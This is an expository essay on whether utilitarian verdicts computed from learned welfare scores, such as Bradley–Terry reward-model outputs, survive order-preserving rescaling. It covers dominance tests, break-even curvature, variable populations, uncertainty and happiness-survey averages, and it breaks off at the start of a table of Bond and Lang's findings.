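# Testing whether utilitarian verdicts from learned welfare scores survive order-preserving rescaling

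## Learned welfare scores and what rescaling them tests

A learned welfare score is a trained model's numerical estimate of how good a situation is for the person in it. Such scores can be used to apply act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever available one produces the most total welfare, counting everyone equally. This involves listing the people the choice affects, scoring each person's welfare under each action, adding up the scores for each action, and choosing the action with the largest sum. Here, a verdict is the statement that one action ranks above another because its scores have the larger sum.

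Suppose action A would leave three people with scores of 9, 2 and 1, while action B would leave them with 4, 4 and 3. A's scores add up to 12 and B's to 11, so the verdict favours A by one point. This is because the first person is 5 points better off under A, which outweighs the other two each being 2 points worse off.

Programmers automated utilitarian arithmetic before they used trained models to supply the numbers. In the JEREMY program, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), the user entered how pleasant each action would be for each person and how likely that was. The program coded pleasure from 2 down to −2 and likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied the two, and summed the products. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) instead trains a language model on about 23,000 pairs of scenarios to output a number for each scenario, with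 the more pleasant of the two getting the higher number.

The change affects where the spacing of the scores comes from. In JEREMY, a very pleasurable outcome counts exactly twice as much as a somewhat pleasurable one because its programmers assigned them scores of 2 and 1. When a model learns from comparisons, nobody specifies such a ratio. Each comparison records only which of two situations people prefer, so a model that gets every order right could still space its scores in many different ways, and the sum of the scores depends on that spacing.

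### Order and spacing

The finishing order of a race is ordinal information. It shows who came first, second and third, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or by a minute. The finishing times add cardinal information, such as whether the gap between first and second was three times the gap between second and third.

A rescaling is any strictly increasing function applied to the scores, such as a square root or a logarithm. It preserves the order of the scores but can stretch or shrink the gaps between them. An affine rescaling only multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32). It changes every gap in the same proportion, so equal gaps stay equal. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C, for example, are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

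Applying the same function to all six scores in the example gives these totals:

| Change to every score | Total for A | Total for B | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11 | A |
| Multiply by 10, add 50 | 270 | 260 | A |
| Square root | 5.41 | 5.73 | B |
| Natural logarithm | 2.89 | 3.87 | B |
| Exponential | 8,113 | 129 | A |

Each person's scores put the options in the same order in every row. The logarithm compresses the top of the scale, so the first person's advantage under A falls from 5 points to 0.81, while the other two people's disadvantages become 0.69 and 1.10. Their combined loss now outweighs the first person's gain. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, making the single 9 so large that it decides the result.

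### When a numerical statement is meaningful

Whether it is fair to take the logarithm depends on what the numbers measure. The standard treatment begins with *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by the changes that leave them still serving their purpose. Mineral hardness is measured on an ordinal scale, so any relabelling that keeps harder minerals higher works as well as the original. Celsius temperature is measured on an interval scale, which allows only affine rescaling. Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so only the unit can change.

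In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. They illustrate this with temperatures. If yesterday's maximum was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F, today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the maximums are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so the statement that today's temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's has no settled truth value unless the scale is specified. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. If the readings are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and the ratio is still 0.95 in Celsius.

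Comparisons of averages pass the test on an interval scale because an affine rescaling applies equally to both averages. For example, it is meaningful to say that the mean maximum temperature was higher in January than in February, but not that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's, because an added constant enters twice on one side and once on the other. Comparisons of utilitarian sums also pass when both actions affect the same number of people. When the numbers differ, the result also depends on the zero point, the score that separates situations good for someone from situations bad for them.

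The logarithm is a permitted change on an ordinal scale, so the verdict that A beats B fails the criterion. Stevens thought that most psychological scales were ordinal and that averaging scores on them was strictly improper, but he saw no point in outlawing a practice that often led to fruitful results. He advised caution, because a mean computed on an ordinal scale is wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

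Some rules use only the order of the scores. The middle score in the example is 2 under A and 4 under B, so a rule that ranks actions by the median ranks B above A in every row of the table. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) applies rules of this family to health policy, partly because they can work with ordinal utilities. The drawback is that a median does not reflect strength of feeling, so raising the first person's 9 to 9,000 would not change the ranking.

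The square-root row can also be read as a change in the ethical theory, with the welfare scale left as it was. Prioritarians think a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, and one prioritarian formula, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, raises each person's welfare to a power between 0 and 1, such as 1/2 (the square root), before adding. On this reading, B wins because the theory is no longer utilitarian. In a rescaling test, the theory stays utilitarian and everyone's life stays the same, while the numbers representing their welfare change. Morreau and Weymark (2016) make a related criticism in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, that the usual formalism of social choice cannot distinguish a real change in well-being from a change in the scale that represents it.

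### Comparing one person with another

So far we have applied the same function to everyone's scores, which is called a common rescaling. This assumes that the three people's scores are already on one scale, and that assumption needs its own defence. For example, if two hospital patients rate their pain at 7 and 5, the first may be in more pain or may just use high numbers more freely. Interpersonal comparability means that one person's score, or change in score, can be meaningfully compared with another's.

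The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparisons of levels from comparisons of units. A level comparison is about whether one patient is worse off than the other. A unit comparison is about whether a painkiller would help one patient more than the other, and by what ratio. Utilitarian addition requires unit comparisons because it weighs one person's gain against other people's losses. It does not require level comparisons. If the first person's scores under A and B both rise by 100, both sums rise by 100 and A's sum is still one point higher.

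Rescaling each person's scores by a different function can reverse the verdict, even if every function is affine. For example, halving the first person's scores and leaving the other two people's alone makes the totals 7.5 for A and 9 for B. Knowing how each person's own gaps compare is therefore not enough to support a sum. *Social Choice Theory* gives the precise requirement that the scores may shift by a different constant for each person, but any multiplier must be the same for all. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves a result in the opposite direction, that a planner must be a utilitarian if they meet conditions in the style of Kenneth Arrow's theorem on collective choice and use only this much information about comparable utilities.

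How hard it is to compare welfare between people depends partly on what welfare is. If it is felt pleasure, which only the person concerned experiences, there is no obvious way to compare two people's levels. The comparison looks easier if welfare consists of objective goods such as health or resources. A single model that scores everybody puts all its outputs on one numerical scale, so the natural first test is to apply the same rescaling to everyone's scores. However, sharing a scale does not establish that a 4 for one person and a 4 for another stand for equal welfare.

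### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons can show how far apart options are, as well as their order, if people disagree or the same person wavers, because the options are then chosen with different frequencies. The Bradley–Terry model, commonly used to train the reward models that score chatbots' answers, estimates these distances from the frequencies. It assumes that the log-odds that people prefer one option to another equal the difference between the two options' scores. If the scores differ by *d*, the probability of choosing the higher-scored option is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), which approaches one half as *d* approaches zero.

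Suppose 75% of people prefer a walk in the park to a quiet evening at home, and 90% prefer the evening to a long wait in a queue. In the model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds for the walk over the evening are 3 to 1, so the walk scores ln 3, or about 1.10, above the evening. The odds for the evening over the queue are 9 to 1, so that gap is ln 9, or about 2.20, exactly twice as large. If the queue scores 0, the evening scores 2.20 and the walk 3.30.

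The model predicts that about 96% of people will prefer the walk to the queue, because the gap between the two scores is 3.30, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1. If only 90% did, no set of scores could match all three percentages. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states more generally that scores can match the percentages only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and that the scores are then unique up to an added constant. Passing this check does not show that the scores measure welfare, because a steady bias towards familiar formats or short answers would also pass it.

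Uniqueness up to a constant rules out taking a logarithm of the scores, but it holds only for one way of writing the formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write it both with utilities and with the logarithms of those utilities. In the version with utilities, the probability of choosing an option is its utility divided by the pair's total. The three situations then get 27, 9 and 1, and the percentages are the same, since 27 out of 36 is 75% and 9 out of 10 is 90%.

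One action gives two people a quiet evening each, and another sends one of them to the park and the other to the queue. Adding the logarithmic scores favors the two evenings, by about 4.4 to 3.3, but adding the utilities favors the park and the queue, by 28 to 18. Both sets of numbers fit every choice equally well. Suppes and Zinnes, who list six such formulas for the same data, concluded that the only objective ground for preferring one was computational convenience.

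The choice of scale is harmless for many purposes. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used to pick the best answer needs to be right only up to a monotone transformation, since the top answer stays on top. Adding scores across people requires more than a correct ranking.

The ratio between gaps also depends on the shape of the curve. A Thurstonian model treats each option's utility as a normally distributed random quantity and assumes the option with the higher draw is chosen, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. With equal variances, the gap for a 90% split is then 1.9 times the gap for a 75% split, rather than twice as large. This small difference grows as choices become more lopsided. If the second split were 99%, the ratio would be about 3.4 on the normal curve and 4.2 on the logistic.

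Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that choice frequencies track importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. Because the frequencies are about equal, the model assigns about equal gaps, although the second improvement matters far more. They add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so nobody has observed the frequency for that pair. They also prove that no training method restricted to ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model, in a setting that adds up quality across a chatbot's prompts rather than welfare across people. The trade-off there has the same form as the one between A and B, with a large gain in one place and smaller losses elsewhere.

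One can test any verdict that rests on learned scores by putting the scores through a strictly increasing function, adding them again and checking whether the same action wins. A flip shows that the verdict depends on the scale, but not that the scale was arbitrary, since there may have been good evidence for the original spacing. Survival under only a few functions, or functions all of one kind, does not show that the verdict rests on order alone. For example, someone who tried only squares and exponentials on 9, 2, 1 against 4, 4, 3 would find that A wins every time.

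## Which verdicts survive which rescalings

Suppose actions A and B affect the same *n* people and A has the larger raw sum. The verdict survives a rescaling if A still has the larger sum afterwards. A suitable comparison of the scores determines whether the verdict survives every strictly increasing rescaling. Trying the functions one at a time cannot show that it survives all of them, because there are infinitely many.

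| Kind of rescaling | The verdict for A survives all of them exactly when |
|---|---|
| Common affine | Always |
| Common concave | A's *k* lowest scores add up to at least as much as B's *k* lowest, for every *k* from 1 to *n* (generalised Lorenz dominance) |
| Common, any shape | A's sorted scores are at least as high as B's at every position (sorted dominance) |
| Separate, any shape | Every person scores at least as high under A (Pareto dominance) |

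The conditions become stricter down the table, and each implies the ones above it.

### One rescaling for everyone

A's scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and B's are b₁, b₂, …, bₙ. The subscripts refer to positions in the sorted lists, so a₁ and b₁ may belong to different people.

If aₖ ≥ bₖ at every position, then *f*(aₖ) ≥ *f*(bₖ) at every position for any increasing function *f*. Since A's raw sum is larger, A is strictly higher in at least one position, and *f* keeps it strictly higher there. A's rescaled sum is therefore larger too.

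Now suppose that sorted dominance fails, so that aₖ < bₖ at some position *k*. For any threshold between those two scores, at most *n* − *k* of A's scores exceed it, because only those after position *k* can. At least *n* − *k* + 1 of B's scores exceed it, because all those from position *k* upwards do. Adding a fixed amount to every score above the threshold is a strictly increasing rescaling, since it keeps the order and only widens one gap. B's total receives this amount at least one more time than A's, so it exceeds A's total once the amount is larger than A's original lead. If the rescaling must be continuous, a steep ramp from aₖ to bₖ can replace the jump, and the argument still works.

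Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, proved this result for incomes, using a theorem about choice under uncertainty that Quirk and Saposnik had published in 1962. The work was motivated by John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Someone who expects to end up in the lowest place will look only at the worst-off, while someone who thinks every place equally likely has reason to prefer a distribution that is at least as good in every place. Saposnik also showed that if sorted dominance holds, A ranks at least as high as B under every rule that ignores who receives which income and never penalises a higher income. This includes rules that don't add incomes, such as those based on the median or the minimum.

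The idea of letting people swap places is older. Suppes (1966), in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, called one pair of outcomes more just than another if both people do at least as well under it, or would if they exchanged positions, and the reverse is not also true. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, showed that this principle is equivalent to sorted dominance. In one of Suppes's examples, an arbitrator can easily rank four holidays, with Hawaii first, then Florida, New York and Chicago, but finds it very hard to say whether Hawaii for one person and Chicago for the other is better than New York for one and Florida for the other. The comparison is hard because the first pair has the better top holiday and the worse bottom one, and a ranking of the four holidays does not settle which difference matters more.

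### A separate rescaling for each person

If every person scores at least as high under A as under B, no choice of increasing functions can change that, so the verdict for A survives. If even one person scores lower under A, multiplying that person's scores by a large enough number makes their loss outweigh everyone else's gains.

Suppose three people score 7, 2 and 5 under A and, in the same order, 1, 6 and 4 under B. Sorted, the scores are 2, 5, 7 under A and 1, 4, 6 under B. Each sorted score is higher under A, so A has the higher total under every order-preserving rescaling applied to all three people. But the second person scores 4 points lower under A than under B, so rescaling that person's scores alone can reverse the verdict. Doubling them gives A a total of 16 and B a total of 17, and any multiplier above 1.75 also puts B ahead.

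d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain why knowing the relative sizes of each person's own gaps would not help, an argument they credit to Amartya Sen. Comparing two of a person's gaps takes at least three scores, but a choice between two actions supplies only two. If other options may not influence that choice, cardinal information confined to each person adds nothing to ordinal information.

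### Rescalings that only flatten

A concave function has a graph that never gets steeper, so each extra point of score adds no more than the point before it. Square roots and logarithms are concave. Suppose the scores are 4, 4, 4 under A and 1, 4, 6 under B, so A has the higher total, 12 to 11. Sorted dominance fails because B's highest score is above A's, and taking exponentials reverses the verdict, with B ahead 461 to 164. No concave rescaling can reverse it, because the lowest one, two and three scores add up to 4, 8 and 12 under A but only 1, 5 and 11 under B.

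To prove that the condition is sufficient, let dₖ = aₖ − bₖ, and let Dₖ be the running total d₁ + … + dₖ, which the condition requires to be at least zero for every *k*. The rescaled difference *f*(aₖ) − *f*(bₖ) equals sₖdₖ, where sₖ is the slope of the straight line joining the two points on the graph of *f*. (Where dₖ is zero, any slope will do, so borrow a neighbour's.) Both lists of scores rise with *k* and the graph only flattens, so s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ > 0. Regrouping the terms gives A's lead after rescaling:

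(s₁ − s₂)D₁ + (s₂ − s₃)D₂ + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ)Dₙ₋₁ + sₙDₙ

None of the terms is negative, and the last is positive because Dₙ is A's raw lead.

For the converse, suppose that A's *k* lowest scores have a smaller sum than B's *k* lowest. If every score is capped at bₖ, B's total becomes the sum of its *k* lowest scores plus (*n* − *k*)bₖ. A's total becomes at most the sum of its *k* lowest scores plus the same amount, so B has the higher total. The cap is flat above bₖ and so not strictly increasing, but adding a small enough multiple of the original score makes it strictly increasing without changing which total is higher.

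Economists usually attribute this result to Anthony Shorrocks (1983), but *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* (Trannoy and Weymark, 2007) traces the fixed-population version to a 1949 paper by Tomić. It credits Shorrocks and Kakwani with extending the result to average welfare in populations of different sizes. The name comes from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income that the poorest people hold, while the generalised curve plots amounts instead of shares.

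The difference between ordinary and generalised Lorenz curves matters when comparing sums. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005), a guide for policy analysts, gives an example with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, in which the third rises to 11. Nobody's income falls, but the share held by the poorest two drops from 20% to 19.1%, and the ordinary Lorenz curves cross. The generalised curves do not cross, and they correctly rank the new distribution higher.

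Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, give a more intuitive equivalent condition. A dominates B in this sense if B's scores can be turned into A's by averaging some of them together and then only raising scores. In the example, averaging 1, 4 and 6 gives everyone about 3.67, and raising each score to 4 gives A.

A mirror-image argument applies to convex functions, whose graphs never get flatter. A verdict for A over B survives every common convex rescaling exactly when A's *k* highest scores add up to at least as much as B's for every *k*. With scores of 9, 2, 1 for A and 4, 4, 3 for B, those totals are 9, 11 and 12 for A and 4, 8 and 11 for B, so A stayed ahead under squares and exponentials however strongly they stretched the scale.

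### Affine rescalings and invariance conditions

Multiplying every score by *m* and adding *c* raises both totals by *nc*, which cancels, and multiplies A's lead by *m*, so no verdict can flip. No other continuous rescaling preserves every verdict. If *f* is not affine, it turns some pair of equal steps into unequal ones. Suppose one action moves one person up the step that becomes the smaller of the two, and the other action moves a second person up the larger one. The raw totals tie. If the first action's raw gain is then made slightly larger, that action wins on raw scores but loses after rescaling.

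Social choice theory has mostly studied whole rules rather than single verdicts. An invariance condition requires a rule to give the same ranking after any permitted change in the welfare numbers. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* with introducing this way of specifying what welfare information a rule may use. Which rules satisfy the condition depends heavily on which changes are permitted.

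If each person's scores may be rescaled by a different increasing function, Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies. A ranking of two options that respects unanimous preferences and ignores all other options must then follow one person's preferences. If everyone's scores must be rescaled by the same increasing function, people's levels of welfare can be compared, but their gains and losses cannot. Roberts explains that the rules left, once names are irrelevant, rank options by the score at one fixed position, such as the middle or the bottom. Adding scores is not one of these rules, because rescaling everyone's scores by the same increasing function can change which option has the higher total. Adding scores does satisfy the condition that allows comparisons only of gains and losses, and d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that it is then the only rule that also meets anonymity, Pareto and independence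 of other options.

So the addition rule fails the common-rescaling condition, although some of its verdicts, like the one for 7, 2, 5, survive every common rescaling. The sorted test that identifies these verdicts lets people swap places, so it requires comparing welfare levels between people, which utilitarian addition does not. For example, adding 100 to the second person's scores under both actions does not affect A's lead, but the sorted lists become 5, 7, 102 for A and 1, 4, 106 for the other action. A then no longer passes the sorted test, because 102 is less than 106.

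### Running the test

For two actions affecting the same number of people, where A has the larger raw sum, the procedure is short:

1. Sort each action's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lists position by position. If A is at least as high throughout, stop, because no common rescaling can reverse the verdict.
3. If A is lower at some position, choose a threshold between the two scores there. More of B's scores than A's will exceed it.
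4. Add a bonus larger than A's raw lead to every score above the threshold, and add the scores up again. B now wins.

Suppose A's scores are 9, 2 and 1, and B's are 4, 4 and 3. Sorted from lowest to highest, they are 1, 2, 9 and 3, 4, 4, so A is lower at the first two positions. One of A's scores and all three of B's are above 2.5. Adding 1 to each score above that threshold raises A's total from 12 to 13 and B's from 11 to 14, which reverses the verdict. Adding 0.5 instead would produce a tie, because B trails by 1 and receives two more bonuses than A.

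When a verdict fails the test, the size of the bonus needed to reverse it is also worth reporting. Suppose one policy leads another by 10,000 points across a million people, and wherever the other policy has more people above a threshold, it has just one more. The verdict fails the test, but a single bonus can reverse it only if crossing one threshold is worth more than 10,000 ordinary points. Few people would take such a welfare scale seriously. In an example with a lead of one point among three people, the required bonus is much easier to believe.

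Sampling error can also cause failures, since learned scores are estimates and a difference of 0.01 at one position is enough. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical tests of sorted dominance and generalised Lorenz dominance for income data, and illustrate them with Canadian census figures. These tests account for sampling uncertainty, but detecting an error that the model makes for everyone, such as underrating chronic pain, would need separate evidence.

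#### Checks that use only logarithms and exponentials

A common shortcut is to try one function that compresses the top of the scale and one that stretches it. Scores of 2, 3, 9 under A and 1, 4, 8 under B show how this can mislead:

| Function applied to every score | Total for A | Total for B | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 13 | A |
| Natural logarithm | 3.99 | 3.47 | A |
| Exponential | 8,131 | 3,038 | A |
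| S-curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−4(*u* − 3.5))) | 1.12 | 1.88 | B |

A's middle score is 3 and B's is 4, so some order-preserving function must reverse the verdict. The steep S-curve does so because summing the scores it rescales is almost the same as counting the scores above 3.5, and B has two of these while A has one.

Trying more powers, logarithms or exponentials would not have found the reversal. A's lowest one, two and three scores add up to 2, 5 and 14, against 1, 5 and 13, so A wins under every increasing concave function. Its highest one, two and three add up to 9, 12 and 14, against 8, 12 and 13, so it also wins under every increasing convex function. Only a function that is neither concave nor convex throughout, such as one that is steepest in the middle, could reverse the verdict. The S-curve does not have to be especially steep, since replacing the 4 in its formula with any number above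 about 0.54 still reverses the verdict.

#### More than two actions

When there are many actions, running the test on every pair gives a partial ranking, which places some actions above others and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. Foster and colleagues call this a unanimity ordering, because it keeps only the comparisons that hold under every admissible way of measuring welfare. Suppose a third action gives scores of 3, 2 and 1. The first two actions, with scores of 9, 2, 1 and 4, 4, 3, both dominate it, so the test rejects the third action but leaves the first two unranked.

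An action may be unable to win under any order-preserving rescaling even if no single alternative dominates it. Suppose A gives four people 1, 1, 8 and 8, B gives them 4 each, and C gives them 1, 3, 3 and 7. Neither A nor B dominates C, but their combined scores (1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8) dominate two copies of C's (1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7). A's and B's totals together therefore exceed twice C's under any common rescaling, so at least one of them beats C. A pairwise test would keep C on the list of possible winners, so finding the exact list also requires testing such combinations.

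Suppes recognized early that partial rankings are weak and expected that no very elaborate theory of action could be based on one. Adding up raw scores lets us compare every pair of options, but it assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. An intermediate approach is to choose a family of plausible rescaling functions and measure how much rescaling within that family it takes to change the verdict.

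### Break-even curvature

A convenient family of strictly increasing rescalings is *f*(*u*) = (e^(λ*u*) − 1)/λ, with *f*(*u*) = *u* when λ = 0. Negative values of λ flatten the top of the scale, positive values stretch it, and values near zero leave the scores almost unchanged. The break-even curvature is the nonzero λ at which the two totals are equal, if there is one.

For 9, 2, 1 against 4, 4, 3, the subtracted ones and the division by λ cancel, leaving the equation

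e^(9λ) + e^(2λ) + e^λ = 2e^(4λ) + e^(3λ)

Apart from λ = 0, its only solution is about −0.056.

| λ | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.86 | 13.34 |
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.00 |
| −0.03 | 10.81 | 10.41 |
| −0.056 | 9.93 | 9.93 |
| −0.1 | 8.70 | 9.19 |

The slope of *f* at a score *u* is e^(λ*u*). At the break-even point, a small gain at a score of 9 therefore adds about 64% as much as the same gain at a score of 1. Someone who thinks the scale could easily overstate gains at the top by that much should not rely on the verdict, but someone with good evidence that gains at 9 and 1 count nearly equally can.

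For small λ, *f*(*u*) is close to *u* + λ*u*²/2, so the break-even value is roughly minus twice A's lead divided by the amount by which A's sum of squares exceeds B's. Here the sums of squares are 86 and 41, so the estimate is −2/45, or about −0.044. This is rough, but close enough to show that a small negative λ can reverse the verdict. The formula can give a break-even value where none exists. For 2, 3, 9 against 1, 4, 8, it gives −2/13, although A wins at every value of λ.

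#### Units and added constants

The function depends on λ only through the product λ*u*. If a programmer multiplies every score by 10, the break-even value changes from −0.056 to −0.0056, although the choice is the same. Values of λ from two models are therefore comparable only if the models' scores are in comparable units. The ratio of slopes at two named situations, such as the 64% above, does not depend on the units.

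Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the λ at which the totals balance, because it multiplies every e^(λ*u*) by the same number. Few transformations have this property. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) presents a theorem of Eric Maskin's about rules that add up continuous, increasing transformations of people's scores. If adding the same constant to everyone's score must never change the ranking, the transformation must be linear or exponential. If a common change of unit must never change the ranking either, only ordinary utilitarian addition remains.

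Exponentials therefore suit scores whose zero has no meaning, such as Bradley–Terry scores. The unit of a Bradley–Terry score does have a meaning, one unit of log-odds, so λ is interpretable. At λ = 1, the family turns these logarithmic scores into utilities proportional to choice probabilities, apart from a subtracted constant. In the example of two quiet evenings against a walk and a queue, the verdict changes at a λ of about 0.44, slightly less than halfway from the logarithmic scores to those utilities.

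Logarithms are much less suitable. They are undefined for zero or negative scores, which models trained on comparisons commonly produce, so an analyst has to add a constant first, and the choice of constant can change the verdict. If A's scores are 9, 2, 1 and B's are 4, 4, 3, B has the higher sum of logarithms. B still does after adding 13 to every score, but A does after adding 14. The verdict under logarithms is therefore not well defined unless there is a reason to put zero in a particular place.

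### When the actions affect different numbers of people

The comparisons so far have assumed that both actions lead to the same number of people, so added constants cancel. Suppose instead that one action leads to two people with scores of 5, and another leads to three people with scores of 3. The totals are 10 and 9. Adding 2 to every score, a simple affine rescaling, changes the totals to 14 and 15 and reverses the verdict, because the constant is added twice to the first total and three times to the second.

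Comparing such totals requires a zero point, also called the neutral score, which comparisons between situations do not supply. If a model learns only that one situation is better than another, both could be wonderful or both terrible. Roberts notes that even with full comparability of levels and differences, one cannot distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches, and that judging an increase in population requires some independent norm. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, likewise find that the information needed to avoid impossibility results is more demanding when the population varies than when it is fixed.

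Population ethicists also distinguish the neutral score from the critical level, the score at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Classical utilitarianism sets the two equal. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a critical level above neutrality, to avoid the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live well. But adding someone whose life is worth living can then count as making the outcome worse.

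Choosing a critical level makes the fixed-number tests usable again. Trannoy and Weymark add imaginary people at that level to the smaller population until both populations are the same size, which by definition doesn't change its value. In one example, they compare five people at 5, 5, 10, 15 and 25 with four people at −20, 0, 20 and 40. With a critical level of 10, the second list becomes −20, 0, 10, 20 and 40. Adding the scores from lowest to highest gives running totals of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 60 for the first population and −20, −20, −10, 10 and 50 for the second. The first population's total is higher at every step, so its lead survives every concave rescaling that is also applied to the critical level. Its lead does not survive every common rescaling, because its fourth-lowest score is 15 and the second population's is 20.

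If the critical level is above 20, the second population has the larger total after padding, and neither dominates the other. Trannoy and Weymark also prove that if the concave test favours the same population at both ends of a range of critical levels, it favours that population everywhere in between. Someone who is unsure of the critical level but confident of a range therefore needs to check only the two ends.

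Using averages would remove the dependence on the zero point, but it would change the theory to average utilitarianism, under which one person at 5.1 is a better population than a million people at 5.

### When outcomes are uncertain

If an action might lead to several outcomes, a program can rescale each outcome's score and then average, or average first and then rescale. The two orders generally give different answers. Han (2014), in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, derives this from Jensen's inequality. When the outcome is uncertain, the average of the rescaled scores is larger than the rescaled average if the rescaling function is strictly convex, and smaller if it is strictly concave.

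Suppose option A gives one of two people, chosen by a fair coin toss, a score of 10 and the other 0, while option B gives both people 4 for certain. Each person's average is 5 under A and 4 under B. If the program averages before rescaling, A Pareto-dominates B, and no order-preserving rescaling of the averages can reverse the verdict. If it takes square roots of the outcome scores before averaging, each person's average is 1.58 under A and 2 under B, so the verdict changes to B.

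Whether a fair test rescales before or after averaging depends on what the model scored. If it scored definite outcomes and a program then weighted them by probability, as JEREMY did with its pleasure ratings, the rescaling should come before the averaging, because a different welfare scale would have changed the numbers at that point. If the model gave a single score to a description of the whole gamble, the rescaling applies to that score.

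In the first case, the sorted test still works if we weight each score by its outcome's probability. The verdict for A survives every common rescaling of the outcomes exactly when, for every threshold, the expected number of people above it is at least as large under A as under B. At a threshold of 3, the expected number is one under the coin toss and two under the certain option, so the verdict for A does not survive every such rescaling.

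Han recommends the same kind of comparison for a single decision maker, using curves that show the probability of falling below each score. Han warns, however, that the curves will usually cross in real decisions. One possible tie-break is to prefer the option whose curve is better over more than half of the probability range, but Han found that this can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Ranking options by their medians avoids this, but Han found no good reason to favour the median over any other percentile.

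## Happiness surveys: how often rescaling reverses a published result

Happiness surveys raise the same problem as learned welfare scores, and economists have argued about it for years. Interviewers for the General Social Survey ask Americans whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Other surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Researchers usually code the answers as consecutive whole numbers, then compare group averages or use regressions to estimate the effects of income, unemployment or marriage. This assumes that the steps between neighbouring answers are all equally large, although respondents only picked from an ordered list.

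The problem became disputed when Bond and Lang (2014) argued, in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, that happiness survey answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the argument in 2019.

### Why two groups' averages can swap

Each answer covers a range of happiness. People say they are "very happy" if their happiness is above some cut-off, and "not too happy" if it is below a lower one. To estimate a group's average happiness, a researcher can assume that happiness follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and find the mean and standard deviation that would produce the observed percentage of each answer. With three possible answers, the researcher can set the lower cut-off to 0 and the upper one to 1, and the percentages then determine the mean and standard deviation.

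If two groups' scores follow normal curves with different standard deviations, the more spread-out group has a larger share of people above any high enough threshold and below any low enough one. Neither group then has sorted dominance over the other, so some order-preserving rescaling reverses the order of their averages. Only equal standard deviations would prevent this, and estimates from two real groups are almost never exactly equal.

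Suppose two groups have normally distributed happiness scores. The first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The first group is happier on average, but replacing every score *h* with e^*h* reverses the ranking. If the original scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is e^1.5, or about 4.5, for the first group and e^1.925, or about 6.9, for the second. The second group gains more because about 7% of its members originally score above 3, compared with 2% of the first group.

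A gentler exponential would also work. If we use e^(*ch*) instead, the two means are equal when

*c* = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

which is 0.32 in this example. Any larger *c* puts the second group ahead. At 0.32, each unit of happiness counts about 1.4 times as much as the unit below it. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, *c* has to be negative, which stretches the bottom of the scale instead. This is the break-even curvature λ under another name, with the distance between the first two cut-offs as its unit.

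Even before any rescaling, the assumed normal curve can give the group with better answers a lower mean. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 55% of each group are not too happy. In group A, 25% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy, compared with 30% and 15% in group B. A's answers look better, but its fitted mean is −0.18, against −0.14 for B. A has more people at the top and the same share at the bottom, so its fitted curve is wider. Because more than half of each group is below the lower cut-off, a wider curve must have a lower mean to keep the same share below it.

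### Nine well-known findings

In an empirical appendix to the published article, Bond and Lang (2018) tried this on nine findings from happiness research. They first checked whether the answers alone could rank any two groups, without assuming how happiness is distributed. This requires, at a minimum, that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest. No comparison met this condition. Malaysia came closest, since none of its 1,300 respondents said they were "not at all happy", but people in every other country used every answer.

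Bond and Lang then fitted normal curves, rejected equal spreads wherever they had the data to test for them, and applied exponential rescalings:

| Finding | What rescaling does to it |
|---|---|
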